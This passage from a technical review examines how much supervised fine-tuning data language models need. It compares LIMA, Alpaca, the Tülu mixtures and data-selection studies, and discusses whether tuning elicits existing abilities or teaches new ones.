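More recent models show the same effect. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they trained it only on known facts, its accuracy stayed near 96%.

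They suggest that forgetting comes mainly from interference between new facts and similar old ones, whereas the 2024 study suggested that the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge. In one test they taught models invented facts, using either realistic names or random strings. After learning that "Bergadena", a made-up city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million facts about random strings caused almost no forgetting, though a general habit of guessing should have done harm in both cases.

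The problem also appears with ordinary instruction data, but it is smaller and partly avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples using standard SFT, self-distillation, and a method that updates only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Self-distillation adds a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself.

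| Training | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both alternatives left the model better at recalling facts than it was before tuning, so tuning can turn a base model into an assistant without the loss seen under standard SFT.

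A small dataset may provide most of the improvement in recall. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) tuned five Llama models on between 60 and 1,920 factual questions, and accuracy peaked at 240. Training on more questions often reduced accuracy, by an amount that depended on how well the model already knew the facts in the training data.

### Removing what the base model cannot recall

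If unfamiliar facts in the training responses lead a model to invent things, a developer could remove those facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) tried this on 3,468 real conversation openings with written replies. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each reply into separate claims and uses several questions to check whether the base model can recall each one. Another model then rewrites the reply without the claims the base model couldn't recall. The base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge.

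They tested the tuned models by asking for short biographies of 500 people and checking each claim against Wikipedia. For comparison, they included an existing filter that removes claims to which the base model assigns low probability, and a model tuned on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction mixture. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
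|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Probability filter | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |
| Tülu 3 | 1 | 2,689 | about 5,100 | 34.4% |

The larger mixture made the biographies shorter but not more reliable. Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the correct ones, and the model refused to write biographies for half of the people. The probability filter removed fewer errors but lost almost no correct information.

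The study's main score makes Recall Rewrite look better because it counts a refusal as a perfectly accurate answer. By that measure, the method raised accuracy from 34.1% to 76.4%, but average accuracy was about 52% among the biographies the model wrote. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the method made the model more cautious but did not enable it to supply more correct facts.

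## How do thousand-example sets compare with larger mixtures?

Large instruction mixtures combine many smaller datasets, most of them chosen to improve a particular skill. Two of the best documented, both from the Allen Institute for AI, are Tülu 2 (2023), with about 326,000 examples, and Tülu 3 (2024), with about 939,000. They cover far more kinds of task than LIMA does, so any difference in results may reflect the variety of tasks as well as the number of examples.

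### What the Tülu mixtures contain

The Tülu 2 training mixture includes LIMA. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which introduced Tülu 2, lists 1,030 LIMA examples as carefully curated data. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), Ivison, Zhang and colleagues count 1,018, or 0.3% of the mixture. About a third of the mixture is ShareGPT conversations, and another 30% comes from FLAN, a compilation of older language-processing tasks. Most of the rest is machine-written, including 20,000 programming exercises.

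Tülu 3 gives more space to specific skills, and just over half of it is mathematics and code:

| Purpose | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15% |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 12% |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11% |
| Multilingual tasks | 100,000 | 11% |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 29,980 | 3% |

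In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) first looked for skills in which a Llama 3.1 model tuned on Tülu 2 lagged behind the best models. They built a separate mixture for each skill to see how high the score on that skill could go, then combined the mixtures and adjusted the result. To fill gaps in the public data, they had GPT-4o write new problems from the viewpoints of many invented people, which kept the problems varied.

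Replacing Tülu 2 with Tülu 3 raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's GSM8K score from 60.4% to 76.2% and its IFEval score from 42.3% to 72.8%. Its MMLU score hardly changed, going from 61.8% to 62.1%. The team then removed parts of the mixture to see what each contributed:

| Data removed | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 |
| Mathematics | 62.2 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 12.0 |
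| Real conversations with GPT-4 | 61.0 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 |
| Problems based on invented people | 62.4 | 76.8 | 53.6 | 13.5 |

Each kind of data mainly improved the skill it targeted, much as Dong and colleagues had found when they mixed chat with mathematics and code. The large effect on IFEval partly reflects practice for the test, because the team built those examples around the same 25 types of constraint. The problems based on invented people also included about 50,000 grade-school mathematics questions, but removing these problems did not lower GSM8K scores, apparently because the remaining mathematics data was enough.

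Lambert and colleagues also tuned the model on smaller samples of the mixture with the same proportions. The average score kept rising up to the full mixture, with large gains on GSM8K, but TruthfulQA fell. After tuning on the full mixture, the model had a win rate of only 12.4% on AlpacaEval, which preference tuning then raised to 33.5%. A large SFT mixture therefore does not guarantee answers that judges like or, as Olmo 3's results in conversation showed, good answers in later turns.

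### A thousand examples against a million

Zhao and colleagues compared sizes within one collection in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They started with OpenHermes-2.5, which has about a million examples from several sources, and selected the 1,000 with the longest responses. In one version they ignored the sources, and in another they kept all of them represented. They tuned Mistral-7B on each set and measured its MT-Bench score:

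| Training data | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| 1,000 longest, ignoring the source | 6.83 |
| 1,000 longest, with all sources represented | 6.97 |
| The full million | 7.22 |

The model tuned on the better small set came within a quarter of a point of the one tuned on a collection a thousand times larger. That is a small difference on a ten-point scale, especially with only 80 questions. But mathematics and coding are two of MT-Bench's eight categories, so a model could be much worse at both and still have only a slightly lower overall score.

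The choice of examples can matter far more than this. With Llama-2-7B as the base model, 1,000 random OpenHermes examples gave a score of 4.06 and the 1,000 longest gave 4.18, but the 1,000 shortest gave only 1.46.

#### Why LIMA's win over Alpaca is hard to interpret

Zhao and colleagues also compared LIMA with Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Each pair of numbers below lists the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, then the MT-Bench score.

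| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 2.74 / 3.95 | 5.64 / 5.18 | 6.76 / 6.18 |
| All of Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 2.74 / 3.74 | 3.90 / 5.40 | 3.42 / 5.35 |
| Alpaca's 1,000 longest | 3.16 / 3.96 | 4.80 / 5.32 | 7.13 / 5.80 |
| The same 1,000, rewritten | 6.00 / 4.18 | 8.44 / 6.09 | 11.74 / 6.00 |

LIMA won four of the six comparisons, tied one and lost one. The two datasets differ in quality as well as size, so this does not show that 1,000 examples are better than 52,000. LIMA is mostly carefully filtered human writing, whereas Alpaca's machine-written responses include wrong answers and empty outputs. Some of Alpaca's instructions are impossible for a text model, such as requests to generate an image.

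The Llama-2-7B model tuned on LIMA also wrote answers more than twice as long as the one tuned on Alpaca, which may have influenced the judge. Zhao and colleagues trained on LIMA for 15 epochs with texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and on Alpaca for three to five epochs with texts cut off at 512 tokens. LIMA's win shows that a small, careful dataset can beat a large, flawed one, but it doesn't show how 52,000 equally careful examples would have done.

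Subsets of Alpaca give a fairer comparison, because the same model wrote all the responses. With all three base models, training on the 1,000 longest examples gave a higher win rate than training on the full set, although the full set gave a slightly higher MT-Bench score with Llama-2-13B. With Llama-2-7B, 1,000 random Alpaca examples and all 52,000 gave the same MT-Bench score, 3.74. Most of Alpaca seems to have added little to performance on these tests.

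The last row of the table shows the effect of quality more directly, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewriting changed neither the prompts nor the number of examples. The win rate still nearly doubled with Llama-2-7B and rose by more than half with the other two models.

#### Against Tülu 2

Adding random noise to the inputs during training, a technique called NEFTune, raised the win rate of the Llama-2-7B model tuned on the thousand rewritten examples to 7.88% on this preference test. That is close to the 8.20% scored by a Tülu 2 model with the same base, which had SFT on 326,000 examples and preference tuning on 64,000 pairs.

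Zhao and colleagues' models did too badly at mathematics to be included in the comparison. By contrast, Ivison and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B tuned on Tülu 2 solved 22.7% of GSM8K problems. The two teams may have used different prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Larger samples of Tülu 2 brought only a modest gain in the scores a model judge gave. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* reports that a fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B scored about a third of a point higher with 25,000 examples than with 1,000.

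### Selecting from 5.8 million examples

Most studies of data selection choose around 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000. Ivison and colleagues tested whether the same methods work at the scale developers use. They pooled the full datasets behind Tülu 2, a total of 5.8 million examples, and tuned Llama-2-7B on selections of between 10,000 and 2.5 million.

They tested the models on seven tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, the first version of AlpacaEval, Big-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning problems), and two reading tests, SQuAD in English and TyDiQA in several languages.

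#### How the best method works

The most successful method, RDS+, selects training examples that resemble a few sample questions for the target task. It runs each example through the base model and takes the vector *h*ᵢ that the last layer produces at each token *i*. It then combines these vectors into a single one,

e = Σ wᵢhᵢ, with wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L),

where L is the number of tokens. Later tokens have larger weights because their vectors reflect more of the text. RDS+ measures how closely two examples match by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It goes through the sample questions in turn and adds the closest remaining training example for each, until the set is full. To cover several tasks, it also takes the tasks in turn.

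Ivison and colleagues compared sets of 326,000 examples, the size of Tülu 2:

| Selection method | Average over seven tasks |
|---|---|
| IFD | 35.7 |
| Text the base model predicts worst | 36.6 |
| Text of middling predictability | 41.3 |
| Random | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 47.5 |
| Tülu 2's own selection | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 |

Three of the methods did worse than either kind of random choice. One of them, IFD, favours responses that the base model finds hard to predict even after reading the prompt. Judged only by its AlpacaEval win rate, IFD would look better than Tülu 2's own selection, at 57.4% against 54.4%, but it scored only 17.0 on SQuAD, where Tülu 2 scored 86.9.

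Training on the 326,000 examples that RDS+ selected gave an average score within 0.1 points of training on all 5.8 million. Selections of more than a million examples gave better results than the whole pool. Much of the pool was therefore unnecessary or slightly harmful, but the best results came from sets about a thousand times the size of LIMA.

#### Some tasks depend much more on the selection

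Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the table below, the random sets are balanced across sources. Each task has its own set of 10,000 selected examples, while all seven tasks share a single set of 326,000 selected examples.

| Test | 10,000 random | 10,000 selected | 326,000 random | 326,000 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.3 | 47.5 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 40.2 | 42.9 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
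| GSM8K | 16.5 | 33.9 | 21.8 | 35.2 |
| HumanEval | 28.2 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| TyDiQA | 50.9 | 54.9 | 50.7 | 56.3 |
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 29.0 | 53.5 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| Average | 41.1 | 50.5 | 47.5 | 50.9 |

The choice of examples barely affects MMLU scores. Selecting 10,000 examples for MMLU added only about two points, compared with 17 for GSM8K and 24 for AlpacaEval when examples were selected for those benchmarks. Going from 10,000 random examples to 326,000 had more effect on MMLU, adding about six points. Some of that gain may come from practice with the question format.

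On GSM8K, 10,000 suitable examples worked much better than 326,000 random ones. On average, seven models, each trained on a specialized set and tested on only one task, almost matched a model trained on the single set of 326,000. A large mixture is more useful when one model has to handle every task.

These results are weak evidence about sets as small as LIMA, because the smallest selection was ten times as large. Selecting a small set also takes a lot of computation. By the team's formula, scoring all 5.8 million examples takes nearly 200 times as much as training on 10,000 of them. RDS+ became more efficient than random selection only for sets of about 326,000 examples or more.

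#### Does RDS+ depend on knowing the test?

RDS+ has an advantage because its sample questions come from the same source as the test questions. When Ivison and colleagues instead used prompts from Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, as the samples, the average fell only from 50.9 to 50.4.

The result was very different when RDS+ selected 939,000 examples from the datasets behind Tülu 3 to tune Llama-3.1-8B. The tuned model averaged 76.1 when the selection was based on sample questions from the seven tasks, but 67.3 when it was based on Arena-Hard prompts. The second average was 7.4 points below the 74.7 from a balanced random set of the same size.

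The official Tülu 3 mixture averaged 73.3, slightly below the random set. That comparison is unfair to Tülu 3, because the mixture was also designed to teach safe answers and precise instruction-following, which none of the seven tasks measures directly.

### How little data can cover a mixture?

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested sets closer to LIMA's size. They drew 50,000 examples from Tülu 3 and tuned OLMo 2 7B on subsets of 500 to 12,500. Their method is designed for coverage, meaning that the subset should represent every part of the larger dataset. It converts each example into a vector, groups similar vectors into as many clusters as there are examples to select, and takes one random example from each cluster.

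They based this method on earlier experiments with three multiple-choice datasets, in which they measured how well a subset represented the full data. Let P be the share of the full dataset in each cluster and Q the share of the subset. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the subset has the same proportions as the full dataset. Subsets with higher divergence tended to produce less accurate models, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Methods that picked the most difficult examples had poor coverage and often did worse than random selection.

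On Tülu 3, the coverage method gave these results:

| Examples | MMLU | Big-Bench Hard | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61.6 | 48.6 | 30.5 |
| 2,500 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 31.8 |
| 5,000 | 62.7 | 49.6 | 34.9 |
| 7,500 | 62.1 | 48.9 | 39.6 |
| 12,500 | 62.6 | 48.4 | 40.2 |
| All 50,000 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

A model tuned on 2,500 examples, 5% of the 50,000-example set, matched one tuned on the full set on both MMLU and Big-Bench Hard. On Big-Bench Hard, 500 examples were enough. The 50,000 examples are about a twentieth of Tülu 3, so this does not show that 2,500 examples can replace the whole mixture. Pandia and colleagues also don't compare these scores with the untuned model's. If the untuned model already scored nearly as high, tuning on the small subsets added little.

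A poor choice of 500 examples could still greatly reduce performance. Tuning on the 500 examples where the model's confidence varied most during training gave a score of 7.5 on Big-Bench Hard, compared with 47.4 for a random 500. The problems require exact answers, and the model may have stopped giving them in the expected form.

#### Coding needed more

On coding, by contrast, HumanEval scores kept rising with the number of examples, and the model tuned on 12,500 still scored 5.7 points below the one tuned on the full set. A problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts passes.

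Individual HumanEval scores are noisy. A model tuned on 2,500 random examples scored 36.5, while one tuned on 5,000 scored only 31.1. But none of the 30 results from six selection methods at five sizes reached the full set's 45.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Some of the gap may come from training time. The team trained for three epochs on every subset, so the model received about 12 weight updates with 500 examples and almost 1,200 with 50,000. Training longer on the small subsets might have narrowed the gap.

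### Smaller versions of recent mixtures

Stronger models may need only a small part of a mixture, even for mathematics and coding. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tuned Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 70,000 of its 2 million SFT examples. They averaged five runs for each result. Their best method, CRDS-W, resembles RDS+ but first removes redundant information from the vectors.

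| Training data | GSM8K | MMLU | MBPP (coding) | Big-Bench Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 million | 90.8 | 78.5 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| 70,000 at random | 91.3 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 78.4 | 82.6 |
| 70,000 by response length | 89.0 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 57.7 | 74.2 |
| 70,000 by CRDS-W | 92.6 | 78.0 | 84.3 | 81.0 | 84.0 |

Training on a random 3.5% of the data lowered the average score by less than a point, and training on examples chosen by CRDS-W beat training on the full set on every test except MMLU. Choosing examples by length, which had worked well for Zhao and colleagues, lowered the average by nine points, so a rule that improves chat scores can damage other abilities. Shu and colleagues also chose their examples to resemble the tests, and their 70,000 examples are still 70 times as many as LIMA's.

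Another way to shrink a mixture is to choose better responses to its prompts. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) gathered several responses to each prompt from the training data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, then kept the one to which the base model assigned the highest probability. Llama-3.1-8B tuned on these responses did 3.5% better than Tülu 3's SFT model, with about a third as much data and half as many epochs. Some candidate responses came from preference data, where a judge had already chosen them over an alternative, so their quality may explain part of the gain.

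Zhang and colleagues also found that extra responses can lower a model's scores. On a set of reasoning and coding prompts, tripling the number of responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 36.8% to 31.7%. Over 40% of that drop came from one test in which the model writes programs to solve competition mathematics problems.

Careful pruning can also work when it removes much less data. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) combined the best parts of Tülu 3 and another mixture, SmolTalk, into a set 14% smaller than Tülu 3. Models trained on the combined set did better across a range of benchmarks.

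### The smallest sets that were enough

In the table below, a set counts as enough if it scored no more than 0.1 points below the larger set in the same study. The teams tested only a few sizes, so a smaller set might sometimes have been enough. Shu and colleagues, for example, tested no set smaller than 70,000 examples.

| Task | Smallest set that sufficed | Larger set | Model tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
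| Chat preferences (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 1,000 | 52,000 | Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B |
| Chat over two turns (MT-Bench) | None, but 1,000 came within 0.25 points | 1 million | Mistral-7B |
| Reasoning (Big-Bench Hard) | 500 | 50,000 | OLMo 2 7B |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 2,500 | 50,000 | OLMo 2 7B |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | None, but 70,000 came within 0.5 points | 2 million | Ling-mini-2.0 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | None up to 12,500 | 50,000 | OLMo 2 7B |
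| Coding (MBPP) | 70,000 | 2 million | Ling-mini-2.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 70,000 | 2 million | Ling-mini-2.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | None below the full mixture | 939,000 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Average over seven tasks | 326,000 | 5.8 million | Llama-2-7B |

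## Are formats missing, or abilities?

A model tuned on 1,000 examples may fail at a task because it hasn't learned when to use an ability it already has, or because it lacks the ability and needs further training to develop it. Researchers call bringing out an existing ability "elicitation" and building a new one "teaching."

LIMA's failure to turn its answer about the Moon landing into a story fits both explanations. LLaMA 65B was pretrained on many stories and could presumably write one, so LIMA may only have needed training examples in which a follow-up calls for a new text. But revising one's own earlier answer may also be a skill that a model rarely practices when training on web text.

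Elicitation should take few examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which can be correctly answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example can show which kind of reply the user wants. After a few such examples, more should help little, and any remaining errors should come from things the model doesn't know or can't do.

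Teaching should take longer, because a skill can have many parts. If a skill has *n* equally common parts, the average number of random examples needed to show each part at least once is

n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

That is about 519 examples for 100 parts and 7,485 for 1,000 parts. Performance should therefore keep improving well beyond a thousand examples, and models should still make errors of substance after they get the format right. Donoway and colleagues also expect many tasks to involve both processes, with models learning the format early and the ability later.

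A more direct test is to sample the base model many times. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce within a realistic budget of attempts. A base model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so training that makes it succeed the first time is elicitation, however large the gain in accuracy. Most studies of small datasets report only one attempt per question, so their results can't show whether training elicited an ability or created it.

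### The argument from saturation

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* breaks the hypothesis into three claims: that knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, that later training mostly changes style and adds no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples can saturate performance on a task, so that further examples bring no improvement. Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as the number of examples grew into the thousands, and that reasoning errors kept falling after format errors had levelled off. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

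Their version of the claim is stronger than the original. Zhou and colleagues wrote that abilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, and inferred that a rather small set of examples could "sufficiently tune" a model, which is a weaker claim than saying more examples would not improve it further. This defends the original only in part, because someone who needs correct sums would not call a model sufficiently tuned if more examples could raise its accuracy by a third.

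The argument also assumes that bringing out an existing ability takes only a few examples. A model might know every step of a method but apply it unreliably, and it might need thousands of examples to become reliable across many kinds of problem. Slow improvement is therefore evidence against the claim that a thousand examples are enough, but it is weaker evidence that the ability was missing.

Nathan Lambert, first author of *Tülu 3*, rejects the hypothesis but still thinks later training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025), he accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. But he objects to calling such changes superficial, and warns that the gains do not always carry over to harder tasks.

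Lambert's evidence for elicitation is mixed. He reports that better training after pretraining raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged, but the gain could have come from teaching the model new skills. His stronger example is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can achieve more than supervised training on millions of examples, because a few thousand problems seem too few to teach much mathematics. If Lambert is right, an ability can come from pretraining even when a thousand SFT examples fail to bring it out.

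### Measuring a task by the length of a program

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues, replies to the saturation argument by redefining the hypothesis. The definition comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a task T and a target score δ, the complexity is

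C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on T.

A program written from scratch to solve grade-school word problems, such as how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, would be very long because it would have to handle English, arithmetic and the fact that apples and oranges are fruits. But if the program can use a pretrained model, it may be only a short script that puts a few worked examples before each question and passes the text to the model. The length of the shortest such program, not counting the model's weights θ, is the task's complexity given the model, written C(T, δ | θ).

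In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple once a program can use a pretrained model. The difference between the two complexities is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

No method can compute these shortest lengths exactly, so the team looked for short programs that worked. Some added a prompt, some trained the model on compressed examples, and others contained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The team counted the script and any stored data or weights toward a program's length, but not standard software libraries.

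The study tested three base models on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval. With an empty prompt, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Most of those bits were probably the script, since the scripts for the prompting methods take up 3,704 bits. In translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. IFEval required larger programs, and scores peaked at a little over 1.25 megabytes.

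#### Why slow saturation may not refute it

A task's complexity depends on the target score, so the same task can be simple at one score and complex at a higher one. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes. That program is about 275 times as long as the 545-byte one but raised the score by only 6.2 points, and much longer programs barely improved on it. The team suggests that saturating the task may take far more information. On this view, performance can keep rising slowly even if pretraining supplied most of what the model needs.

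The reply is most convincing for a strong model that is already near its highest score. In Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics tests, Llama-3 8B was still improving steadily while its accuracy was below 50%. Similarly, Vergara-Browne and colleagues' smaller models were still far below their best scores with programs of 12.5 kilobytes.

The smallest model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete copy of the model's weights. That is probably a large overestimate of the task's complexity, because a program could instead store the compressed training data, which took up only about 3.75 megabytes, and repeat the training.

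The team also measured complexity after the developers' own later training of SmolLM3. Programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes then made little difference to its GSM8K score, so the training had made good performance easier to reach, as elicitation would. But it had also raised the best score the team could find from 58.4% to 82.8%. Both changes could partly reflect practice for the test, because the developers' data included GSM8K training questions.

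### Are a thousand examples still enough?

The new definition does not support the practical claim that a thousand examples are enough, because it measures the length of the finished program and not the amount of data used to find it. The team trained its mathematics adapters on 395,000 examples, yet a small adapter still counts as a short program.

The claim also fails when we count the training data in bits. The 395,000 examples compress to about 30 million bits, an average of 76 bits each, which is less than ten characters of plain text. They compress so well because the model can already predict most of their text. A program of a few megabytes can therefore hold hundreds of times as many examples as LIMA contains.

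*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. This shows how small a sufficient change to the model can be, but again not how many examples a developer needs to find it.

The redefined hypothesis is also hard to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for an adaptation to count as superficial. Finding a short program supports the hypothesis for that task, but failing to find one proves little because one may still exist. They also could not measure how complex the tasks are without a model.

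Donoway and colleagues' measure, excess description length, is closer to what happens in training. It adds up how many bits the model needs to encode each answer the first time it sees it, then subtracts what the fully trained model would need for the same number of new answers:

EDL = (total bits at first sight) − n × (average bits per new answer after training).

*Bits That Count* compares elicitation with teaching by measuring how much information a model absorbs in training that carries over to new questions. If 100 answers take 300 bits to encode when the model first sees them, and the trained model needs one bit for each new answer, it has absorbed 200 bits. Across tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning, elicitation needed far less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes a single example brought out much of what a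 model could do. A small set can therefore be enough when the model already has the ability, but this does not show which of LIMA's missing skills were present in LLaMA 65B.

### What a model represents and what it answers

Looking inside a model can show whether it has information that its answers don't use. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the truth of a statement from a model's internal activations, then compared the probes with the model's own true-or-false answers. The scores below measure sensitivity, where 0 means no ability to tell true from false, a negative score means getting them the wrong way round, and 4.54 was the maximum on the negated statements.

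| Statements and model | Probe of base model | Base model's answers | Answers after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated, OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Negated, Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Negated, OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 |
| Various facts, Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1.64 |
| Various facts, OLMo 3 7B | 1.89 | 1.61 | 1.35 |

The negated statements said that a city was not in a particular country. The first two base models contained the information needed to judge these statements, but their answers barely reflected it or tended to contradict it. SFT fixed this problem. On statements about various facts, the probes did much worse, and SFT changed the answers only a little. SFT thus helped most when a model already represented the right answer but did not give it.

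These models went through SFT on large mixtures. OLMo 2's mixture contained about 940,000 conversations, including 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true. In a smaller experiment, Laubrock also tuned OLMo 2 7B on a sample of ordinary conversations plus 2,000 examples that each asked whether a person or an AI had written a German news text.

| Test texts | No added examples | Correct labels | Random labels |
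|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved the model's judgements of news and textbook summaries, but made it slightly worse than chance on chat messages. The base model already represented differences between human and AI texts, and the examples trained it to rely on those that work for news. A small set of examples can therefore bring out an ability in one setting and lead to wrong judgements in another.

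#### Which layers change

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last ones turn its internal representation into a prediction of the next token. If SFT mostly changed style, one might expect most of its effect in those last layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base models with versions their developers had tuned by SFT. The similarity between the two versions of OLMo2-32B, on an index where 1 means the same structure, stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the end.

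But the layers that changed most were not the best ones to train for mathematics. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K when LoRA was applied only to a block of layers a little above the middle, and 28% when it was applied to all layers. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% with only the top fifth of its layers trained, against 19% with all of them. Since training only the top layers was not enough, the improvement in mathematics probably involved more than wording.

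Laubrock likewise traced the repair of negated statements to the middle of the network. In OLMo 2, he replaced the base model's internal representation of the statement at layer 12 with the tuned model's. This alone produced 82% of the improvement, with the base model's later layers unchanged. SFT had therefore changed how the model processed the statement, not just how it formatted an existing judgement. This can still be elicitation, because the base model already represented the statement's truth by the time it answered.

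#### Which tokens change

Zhao, Gong and colleagues report that tuning mainly affected stylistic tokens in a token-level comparison by Lin and colleagues, who created the URIAL prompt. This appears to support the idea that tuning is mostly about style. But in Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison, supervised fine-tuning on just three examples changed predictions throughout a response.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and found that their predictions differed little at most positions in answers to AIME problems, even though the training had no penalty for moving away from the base model. But the number of changed tokens can't show whether the base model lacked a format or an ability. One changed word can turn a wrong answer into a right one if it makes the model check its work, while many changed words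 may affect only the tone.

Changes to the weights are no easier to interpret. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* reports that undoing up to 90% of these changes did not harm factual recall and sometimes improved it by more than 10%.

#### Can steering replace tuning?

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a reasoning model's performance without changing its base model's weights. They identified 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step in each reasoning model, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, made that step more likely. They then had the base model write the solution, using the reasoning model to determine when to add each vector.

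This closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on three mathematics tests when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning. When it was tuned by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the average was only 11%, with 15% to 20% for the two largest models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while SFT on another model's solutions teaches it new ones.

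The evidence for elicitation is stronger here than the evidence for teaching. If steering a base model works, the base model must already have been able to do much of the reasoning. Failure is harder to interpret, because the ability may be missing or a handful of vectors may be too crude to bring it out. The SFT models learned from about 800,000 solutions, so the result does not show what training on a thousand would do.

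### Conversation

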